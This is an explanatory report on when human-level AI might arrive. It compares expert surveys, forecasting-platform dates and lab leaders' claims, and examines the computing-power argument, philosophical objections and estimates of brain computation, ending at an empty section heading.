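# Whether human-level AI is near: credible forecasts and hype

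## What is being forecast, and what "credible" means

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. Researchers have been guessing when it will arrive for about as long as their field has existed, and in 2026 their dates still differ widely. Some heads of AI companies and some forecasting groups expect it, or a large step towards it, within about three years. Broad panels of experts give dates around the middle of the century. Critics regard the expectation as hype, or as a religious belief expressed in technical terms.

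Much of the case for an early date is that chips get faster and companies buy more of them, so at some point there will be enough computing power to build a machine that matches the human mind, even if nobody understands the mind well. But published dates refer to different events and are given with different degrees of confidence, so readers learn little from a date unless they know which event it refers to and how sure the forecaster is.

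### Which event the date belongs to

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its central term is high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. For the fourth round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the group invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening. Their combined forecast gives a 50% chance of such AI by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the survey. The group suspects that the sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues.

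Respondents were also asked about the "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for this was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 date for tasks. The gap is surprising because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that was better at every task could presumably fill every job. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so wide, but think that differences in definition and wording explain part of it. Perhaps respondents took "task" to mean a bounded exercise and "occupation" to mean a whole working life, including dealing with clients and unexpected problems. Anyone who quotes 2042 as what AI researchers believe should also quote 2098.

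Most public forecasts call human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term with no fixed meaning. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight competing notions, ranging from doing most economically valuable work to causing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. Language models largely drafted the review, and human researchers checked it.

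The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the most exact definitions of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when more than half the panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions, was 2047.

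Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from volunteers, has two questions about general AI, one with a harder milestone than the other. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a short list of fixed tests, including a form of the Turing test and a school mathematics exam. The "first general AI system" must also have robotic skills. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), an online review, gave the community's dates in February 2026 as February 2028 and July 2033. By late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032, six months later for the easier milestone and nine months earlier for the harder one. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a forecasting site needs criteria that somebody can check, which narrows the target and probably makes the dates earlier. A system could meet these criteria and still be unable to complete a long project or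 come up with a new scientific idea.

Individual leaders tend to be vaguer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in an October 2026 interview that AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports the date without defining AGI and notes that no universally accepted test for it exists. The article does list what Hassabis thought in April was still missing: learning from new experience, better memory, and reasoning without elementary mistakes. The list gives some idea of the system he has in mind, but no one could use it to judge whether a forecast was right.

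The *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, gives even less detail. Its last prediction for the coming twelve months reads only "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his own predictions each autumn, and for the previous year he counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how he could grade this one. The question is fair because, under a loose enough definition, AGI has already arrived. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Under that definition, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small,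 but the contrast with 2050 is too large to be due to sampling chance.

The earliest carefully defined date is for a narrower event than the arrival of human-level AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a date for the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, judged that this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They had moved their dates earlier mainly because of new estimates of how fast work inside the AI company Anthropic is speeding up. A machine that does only AI research falls well short of human-level AI, but it matters to the date because such machines might then build the broader kind, in a loop that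 researchers call recursive self-improvement. The group uses the term "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and its members give that a 35–65% chance before 2028.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some tentative extrapolations point to a smaller step toward human-level AI by mid-2028, when AI would complete months-long AI research projects.

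| Whose forecast | What arrives | Date | Condition reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, Nov 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | None stated separately |
| Benaich, Oct 2026, in Lee | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": a list of tests | August 2028 | None |
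| Hassabis, Oct 2026, in Tom's Guide | AGI, no definition reported | 2028 or 2029 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | October 2032 | None |
| AI researchers, Dec 2024, in Portfolio | Every task, better and cheaper than humans | 50% by 2042 | None |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI by the 90th-percentile definition | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
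| Experts, spring 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI by the 90th-percentile definition | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, Dec 2024, in Portfolio | Every occupation automatable | 50% by 2098 | None |

Some of this spread arises because forecasters are predicting different events rather than disagreeing. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when widespread products use it, and when it measurably affects the economy. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. The lag may be shorter for AI because software spreads faster than wiring. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

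Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. The AI that Lifland and colleagues describe as better than top experts would easily meet the Forecasting Research Institute's ability requirement for AGI. They give it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while the institute's median expert gives AGI, as the institute defines it, about a 20% chance by 2039. The institute's additional requirements for price, commercial release and agreement among panelists explain some of the gap, and evidence that appeared between May and November may explain some too. The rest looks like a dispute about how fast the technology is advancing. Forecasters who share a definition also disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read the same evidence in November and put the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

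### What a single date leaves out

A forecast is a probability distribution that gives the chance that human-level AI will arrive by each year. The median date is the year when that chance reaches 50%, and on its own it doesn't show how the probability is spread over earlier and later years.

At the start of 2027, a forecaster could without contradiction give 2040 as the median date for human-level AI and a 15% chance of arrival before 2030. Waiting times are often modelled with a lognormal curve, on which a wait of less than a quarter of the median is as likely as a wait of more than four times the median. The median wait here is 13 years, and three years is shorter by a factor of about 4.3, so the curve also gives a 15% chance of a wait longer than 4.3 times 13 years, which means arrival after about 2083. The chance of arrival within ten years is roughly 43% on this curve. A newspaper could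 accurately report that the forecaster expects human-level AI in 2040, sees about a one-in-seven chance of it within three years, or thinks it could easily take until the 2080s.

Real forecasts span about as wide a range. The 2023 AI Impacts survey implied a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, according to *Futures of Intelligence*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the middle half of the experts' curve runs from 2039 to 2065.

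Such curves also depend on choices made by the analyst. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the procedure for the AI Impacts data. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a continuous curve through the three points, then combines the individual curves into one, and both steps require judgement. A wide group curve may come from many unsure people or from confident people who disagree with one another. The form of the question can also change the answers. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the probability by a fixed year and others for the year at a fixed probability, and Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

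Several of the dates in the table are conditional, which means that they hold only if something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is the clearest case. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree on the existence of AGI before 2100, and 2050 is the median within that 80%. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40%. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional curve has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the 50% that the experts place at 2050 and the 75% that they place at 2065. That puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The sum is rough, since it combines median answers to separate questions, but it moves the headline date by seven years.

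The condition in the AI Futures forecast works in the same direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superhuman researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nothing hinders development, and that there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent this. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, which makes arrival in 2027 less likely than not, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

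A conditional forecast is not an estimate of the condition's effect, either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of an election, where the chance of an economic downturn if one party wins differs from the effect of that party's victory on the economy. Similarly, human-level AI might come early in futures where governments impose a slowdown, even if the slowdown delays it, because governments would be most inclined to impose one if AI were already improving alarmingly fast.

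### Credible, true, possible, certain

A forecast is credible if its stated reasons justify taking its probabilities seriously. Credible forecasts can still miss, since someone who correctly gives each of ten unrelated events a 70% chance should expect about three of them not to happen. And if everyone agrees at the end of 2027 that AGI has arrived, an unexplained prediction of "AGI 2027" will have been correct even though it gave nobody a reason to believe it beforehand.

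Forecasting errors should lower a forecaster's credibility, especially when they repeat. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A good forecaster can make one such error, but the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* adds that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier tests. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest a fault in the method, and they make the panel's other dates for AI progress less credible. It is harder to say how much they should reduce confidence in its dates for human-level AI, because a programming test covers a small part of intellectual work.

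Human-level AI doesn't allow such a series of trials, because it arrives once or not at all. Forecasting skill on ordinary questions also declines as the questions look further ahead. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study which found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Since even 300 days is less than a year, the credibility of forecasts for 2040 or 2050 has to depend mostly on the quality of their reasons and on how well the same reasoning has predicted nearer events.

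A credible forecast must show more than that AGI is possible. In the Cybernews poll, only 3.9% of the researchers thought AGI could never be built, while 52.4% thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Their near-agreement that AGI is possible is almost no evidence about whether it will arrive in the next ten years. A credible forecast doesn't need to be certain, though. A well-supported 15% chance of AGI before 2030 would deserve attention, even though AGI would probably not arrive by then.

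### How to count computation

The argument from computing power uses two units, FLOP and FLOP/s. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. The two are related in the same way as litres and litres per second. Writers on the subject often mix them up, so it helps to check which one they mean.

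An AI model uses computation during training and again each time someone runs it. In training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and the total number of operations this takes is called the training compute. The Forecasting Research Institute's price limit applies to running the finished model, so a system that matched every professional but cost a hundred times their wages to run would not yet count as AGI for its panel.

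The quantities are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and each step up in the exponent, called an order of magnitude, multiplies the number by ten. In a made-up example, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a single chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. Ten thousand such chips, if they shared the work without loss, would finish in about 28 hours. If the trained model needed 10¹³ FLOP/s to work at the pace of a person, the same chips could then run a million copies of it at once. In general, an organization with enough chips to train a large model can usually run a great many copies of it.

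When computing power grows exponentially, forecasters can be very unsure how much computation human-level AI requires and still be only moderately unsure when it will arrive. If the available computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by ten years, because ten doublings multiply computing power by about a thousand. If it quadruples every year, the same error moves the date by five years. This holds only while the growth continues, and only if computation is what is missing.

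That proviso raises three questions on which the rest of this report depends. Can enough computing power produce human-level AI, even if nobody understands intelligence well? Can better algorithms, which reach the same result with less computation, make it arrive sooner? And how can an outsider tell a credible forecast from faith or hype? Hype here means a claim that goes further than its evidence supports, in a way that draws attention, money or status.

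## The argument that enough computing power makes human-level AI feasible

The argument from computing power goes back at least to the 1970s, and the people who make it seldom write out every step. The full argument has five premises.

1. A physical process produces human intelligence, and a computer can match the results of that process.
2. The process uses a finite amount of computation, and researchers can estimate roughly how much.
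3. Affordable computers will supply that amount within decades.
4. Given that much computation, some brute-force method will find or copy the necessary design.
5. Nothing stops the work first.

Brute-force methods of building AI use large amounts of computation in place of insight into intelligence. For example, engineers might simulate a brain neuron by neuron without knowing why it works, or let programs vary and compete until a capable one appears.

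If all five premises are true, human-level AI is feasible within decades, but they don't imply a specific date. Premise 3 gives a time for the hardware's arrival, but premise 4 sets no limit on how long people then need to find the design. If the computers were ready in 2035, for example, the remaining work might take five years or forty. Human-level AI could also come before 2035, because somebody might find a design that needs much less computation than the brain uses.

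All five premises also have to be true for the argument to work. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true, should give the whole set 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Lowering premise 4 alone to 50% reduces the total to about 33%. These are the chances that this route to human-level AI works. The overall chance of human-level AI is higher, since researchers might also get there by working out what intelligence is.

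### "Moore's law, hence AI"

The popular version of the argument leaves out premise 4 and predicts thinking machines directly from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, collects examples. In one from 1994, a writer named Eder estimates that the brain has about a million times the raw power of the computers of the day. Since computer capacity doubles about every two years, he expects computers to be as powerful as brains in about 40 years. The arithmetic is right, because a million is about twenty doublings. One commenter on the post adds that Eder was talking only about raw power, and his claim is reasonable on those terms. But it would be a mistake to infer that the computers will then think, because that also requires a suitable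 program.

In 1977, the roboticist Hans Moravec recognized that hardware alone was not enough, but he supposed that software would keep pace because big computers are a great help to programmers. The LessWrong post objects that there is no common scale for comparing the two, and that anyone who thinks software matters should try to model its progress. Moravec (1998) made a better argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, where he argued that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware. If that is right, more computing power is some evidence that machines will become more capable, though this still extrapolates from what they have learned to do to what they have not.

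A more recent case shows how easy it is to overlook the missing premise. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber answered "Soon" when asked when computers would be as capable as the brain. He reasoned that computing gets roughly ten times cheaper every five years. He added only in reply to a different question that researchers already know how to build curiosity and creativity into machines, and that this will scale. His first answer depends on that second claim, which is much more controversial than the price of computing.

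Computing power can still be necessary for human-level AI, or nearly so, even if it isn't sufficient. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argues that if computers had stayed at 1970s levels, even a good algorithm for human-level AI would probably have been too slow to experiment with.

Premise 4 has to mean that some method would succeed with roughly the amount of computation in premise 2, which is a much stronger claim than that some method would succeed with unlimited computation. Some commenters argued that known algorithms would already produce general intelligence on a big enough computer, so exponential growth must get there eventually. Others replied that the computation those algorithms need grows too fast. For example, if a method tries every possible program until one works, each extra bit in the length of the program doubles the number of candidates. If computing power doubles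 every two years, forty years of growth lets the search handle programs that are only 20 bits longer, which is less than three characters of text.

### How Vinge, Bostrom and Chalmers handle the missing step

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He told his audience at a NASA-sponsored symposium that he based this "largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The LessWrong post quotes his sentence about hardware as an example of "Moore's law, hence AI", and the description fits when the sentence is read on its own.

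Later in the paper, though, Vinge writes that devising the software will probably be tricky, with many false starts, so the machines will arrive only after hardware has become substantially more powerful than the brain. He treats the problem that premise 4 is supposed to solve as a cause of delay, and gives no reason to think the false starts would end in success. But his forecast doesn't depend on AI alone. He thought computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology might also produce superhuman intelligence, and that enhancing people was probably much easier than building a mind from scratch.

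Vinge also describes what failure would look like. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. He suggests that hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate increasingly complex chip design. On this view, premise 3 depends partly on progress in software, so the two cannot be judged entirely separately.

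In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates how much hardware would match a brain, projects when supercomputers will have it, and discusses the software problem at length. He proposes copying the brain's general principles without modelling it in biological detail. Besides hardware, this requires sensory input, the right learning rules, and a suitable initial structure for the network.

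Cameras, microphones and robot limbs can provide the input. Bostrom thinks the brain may use as few as two or three learning rules, and that neuroscientists were not far from knowing them. He worries more about the initial structure. If each human ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuitry, built up over all of evolution, nobody could copy it without an enormous amount of detailed knowledge.

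His evidence against this is that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, is very flexible. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The neocortex also looks much the same across its regions and even across species. The changes that set humans apart from other animals happened too quickly for evolution to have built in much specific content. This evidence supports the idea that a fairly simple general learning system, given enough experience, could acquire most human abilities.

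Bostrom's argument gives much less evidence about when anyone would know how to build a human-level AI. He guessed fifteen years, which meant 2012, and called it "a wild guess". Although he calculated his hardware dates, the combined forecast can't be firmer than his guess about software. He also thought that backpropagation, a method of adjusting a network's connections by working backwards from its errors, scaled poorly beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers now use it to train networks with billions of connections, so his mistake made premise 4 look harder to meet than it was, at least in that respect.

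Bostrom later added postscripts that distinguish progress in hardware from progress in software. In 2005 he noted that the fastest supercomputer had passed the lower of his two estimates of the brain's processing power, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. If the lower estimate was correct, this is a direct counterexample to the claim that AI follows from Moore's law. It does not refute his own argument, because he had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines. In 2008 he explained that he had meant to present only the case for early superintelligence, and that, all things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033.

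Nick Bostrom has stayed cautious about software. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he calls it almost certain that computers will reach human-level power well before 2050 but says it is harder to rigorously analyse how long the software will take. He adds that people who are confident AI will stay out of reach for a very long time face the same difficulty. In the IEEE Spectrum feature, the economist Robin Hanson gave a forecast that depends heavily on how the software is developed. Hanson expected computers as capable as brains within a century or so if engineers manage to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they don't.

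David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, is the most open about premise 4. In *The Singularity* (2010), he argues that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist "before long", which he defines as within centuries. His first reason is that the brain is a machine that people will become able to emulate, and an emulation that reproduced its patterns of behaviour would be AI. His second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

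Both arguments make human-level AI look possible, but they give less support to the claim that it is feasible within decades. Chalmers supports the first partly by saying that a computer can simulate any physical process as closely as one likes. Simulating a brain particle by particle would take vastly more computation than anyone expects to have, so an argument for feasibility within decades needs some reason to think a coarser simulation would be enough. He concedes that evolution might have needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complex to reproduce, but he still thinks the evolutionary argument makes a good initial case.

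Chalmers argued that hardware trends are a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive, because software was the biggest bottleneck and no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 above one half. So someone can accept that machines will eventually match people, and even that brute force might be enough, without accepting that hardware trends can be used to predict the date.

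### Whether a computer could do it at all

Premise 1 is that a computer can match the results of human thought. It doesn't require the computer to understand anything or be conscious. This matters because the most famous objection to thinking machines is about understanding.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle responds to claims that certain programs understood simple stories. Given a story about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it. Searle imagines being locked in a room with Chinese texts and a set of rules in English. People send in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match characters by their shapes and sends back answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program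 has nothing he lacks, and concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a further reply by the philosopher David Cole. Suppose people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't be about Searle, and his beliefs and memories play no part in producing them. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that the program creates none.

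Philosophers still disagree about whether a computer program can understand anything, but forecasts of human-level AI don't depend on the answer. Searle's Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the program's answers are as good as a native speaker's, though this isn't evidence that anyone can write such a program. If Searle is right, a machine could do all of a person's intellectual work without understanding any of it, and the effects on jobs or science might be much the same as if it did understand. Chalmers avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence only by what a system does.

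An argument from mathematical logic is more threatening, because it would set a limit on performance. Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Any consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic has a "Gödel sentence", which in effect says that the system cannot prove it. The system can't prove it, so the sentence is true. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, took this to show that minds are not machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he reasoned that whatever a machine can prove corresponds to the theorems of some formal system. On his account, the machine cannot produce that system's Gödel sentence as a truth, whereas a human can see that it is true. Lucas later called this a schema for constructing a disproof. For any machine that someone claimed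 was equal to a human mind, he would look for the sentence it could not produce as true.

The physicist Roger Penrose starts from his own reasoning instead. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* lays out his version in four steps. Suppose a formal system F captures everything he can work out. He knows that his reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is a larger system F′ made by adding to F the statement that he is F. He can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove it, so F does not capture all his reasoning.

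The problem with both versions is that they claim to know the system is consistent or sound. Gödel's theorem shows only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person would have to know that a system complicated enough to model a whole human mind never contradicts itself. People make mistakes, so they are in a poor position to say this about their own minds. They also have blind spots similar to a machine's. Lucas could not consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everyone else can see that it is true. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse", and the reply seems strong enough to justify that description.

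Even if the Gödel argument worked, it would directly rule out only the ability to judge the Gödel sentence of a system that models one's own mind, which accountants, lawyers and most mathematicians never need. It would rule out human-level AI only if ordinary thinking also depended on something no computer can do. Penrose suspects that it does, and looks for the source in quantum processes in the brain, which is a separate hypothesis from the logical argument. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build machines that use the same processes. Human-level AI would still be possible in that case, but the argument from computing power would fail, because more operations on ordinary chips would not bring such a machine any closer.

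Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized AI from the 1960s onwards, thought researchers had misunderstood human skill. An experienced driver doesn't look up rules for changing lanes, and much of what people know about rooms and tools comes from having a body and using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreyfus denied that explicit rules for manipulating symbols could capture this background knowledge. If he was right, programs made of such rules would perform badly at many human tasks, so his objection is about performance as well as understanding.

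In reply, Chalmers points out that Dreyfus's view leaves room for the brain to be another kind of mechanism, such as a neural network, which people can also build. A network running on a digital computer still follows rules, but these are rules for updating numbers, and nobody has to write down what a good driver knows. Dreyfus's emphasis on the body is harder to dismiss. If some skills come only from acting in the world, a machine may need a great deal of that experience, through a robot or a good simulation, and more chips alone won't supply it. This is best taken as a doubt about premise 4, because it concerns how a machine could acquire the abilities and leaves open whether it could have them.

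Someone who rejects premise 1 completely would have to hold that something nonphysical affects what the brain does and that no machine could reproduce its effects. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, sees little evidence for this stronger claim but doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

### What could stop the work

Premise 5 can fail even if the rest of the argument is sound. Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Possible defeaters include nuclear war, loss of interest, and deliberate prevention.

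Vinge thought that prevention would fail because automation gives such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Chalmers heard a similar argument from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who doubted that the US government would block AI because a foreign power might then build it first. Bostrom expected commercial demand to overcome any resistance until machines approached human level, but thought strong political opposition might appear then. The rivalry argument works well against a ban by a single country, but it is weaker against an agreement that the main rivals join and can verify, because then nobody gains by being the only one to continue.

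How much a slowdown matters depends on its length. If one company stopped training new models for a few weeks, that would hardly affect a claim about decades, but it might make a forecast for a particular year wrong. The exception is a forecast that assumes no substantial slowdown, as the AI Futures Project's does. A lasting worldwide ban would make premise 5 false for as long as governments enforced it.

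## How much computing power would be enough, and when it arrives

Premises 2 and 3 of the argument concern how much computation human intelligence takes and when people will be able to afford it. Most estimates of the computing speed needed to run a human-level mind are within reach of existing machines. The total computation needed to create one is much harder to estimate. Published figures range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and forecasters who work from computing power get different dates largely because they favour different parts of that range.

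### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written robot-vision programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each reporting on edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. To match the retina, a computer therefore has to perform

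100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes

10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec meant this figure for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each neuron. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one.

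Scaling up from the retina to the brain is the least secure step. Moravec compared their sizes here, but he had earlier compared their numbers of neurons and got 10¹³, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Comparing the neuron counts in the 1998 chapter, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, gives only 10¹².

### Carlsmith's estimates

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He investigated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any intellectual task the brain can do, which may be more than the minimum needed. If the only bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough to build a bridge there, but a better design might need fewer.

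In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) summarizes the estimate he put most weight on, which counts the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. He thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He guesses that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would not add much, though he is unsure about learning.

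Another method extends Moravec's idea of scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling up from them gives between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, although these networks may use more computing power than the task requires.

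Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex. An image-recognition network that handled ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognize, would use 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His middle case assumes that full human performance would take a hundred times more and that the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these inputs "very made-up", so the result only weakly supports the similar estimate from the synapse count.

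His remaining methods use physics and communication. Erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The brain need not work by ordinary FLOP, so this isn't a strict upper limit on the computing power needed to match it, but several experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower. Comparisons between communication inside the brain and inside computers gave estimates from 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

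Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stresses that the science is unsettled, that he isn't a neuroscientist, and that the experts he spoke to may lean towards low figures. Neuroscientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of conditions. That failure shows how little anyone knows about which details of a nervous system matter, since a shortage of FLOP/s can hardly explain it.

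Because of that ignorance, copying a brain would take more computing power than matching its abilities. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for simulating a human brain: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of firing neurons, 10²² if it includes the cells' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10²⁵ if it includes their chemistry. Engineers who don't know what they can leave out may have to run a more detailed simulation, which could require many times Carlsmith's figure.

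### Dettmers's much higher figure

In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that a single neuron does far more processing than simple models account for. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure, and thought even this was an underestimate. He concluded that computers would not match the brain this century.

Readers of *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, a response to Dettmers, replied that a brain has to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, so much of its complexity may exist to save energy and space. Engineers without those limits could do the same work more simply. One reader thought Dettmers was overconfident rather than wrong, which seems fair. Carlsmith mentions a detailed neural-network model of single neurons that could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s. It is still disputed whether a machine has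 to reproduce all of this neural activity to think as well as a person.

The price depends heavily on the answer. By Carlsmith's figures, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten of these chips would supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $100,000, while 10²¹ FLOP/s would take ten million chips and cost $100 billion. But if computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, as Schmidhuber assumed in his forecast, a millionfold gap closes in 30 years. Dettmers's conclusion about the century therefore also depends on hardware progress slowing greatly.

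### Running a mind and training one

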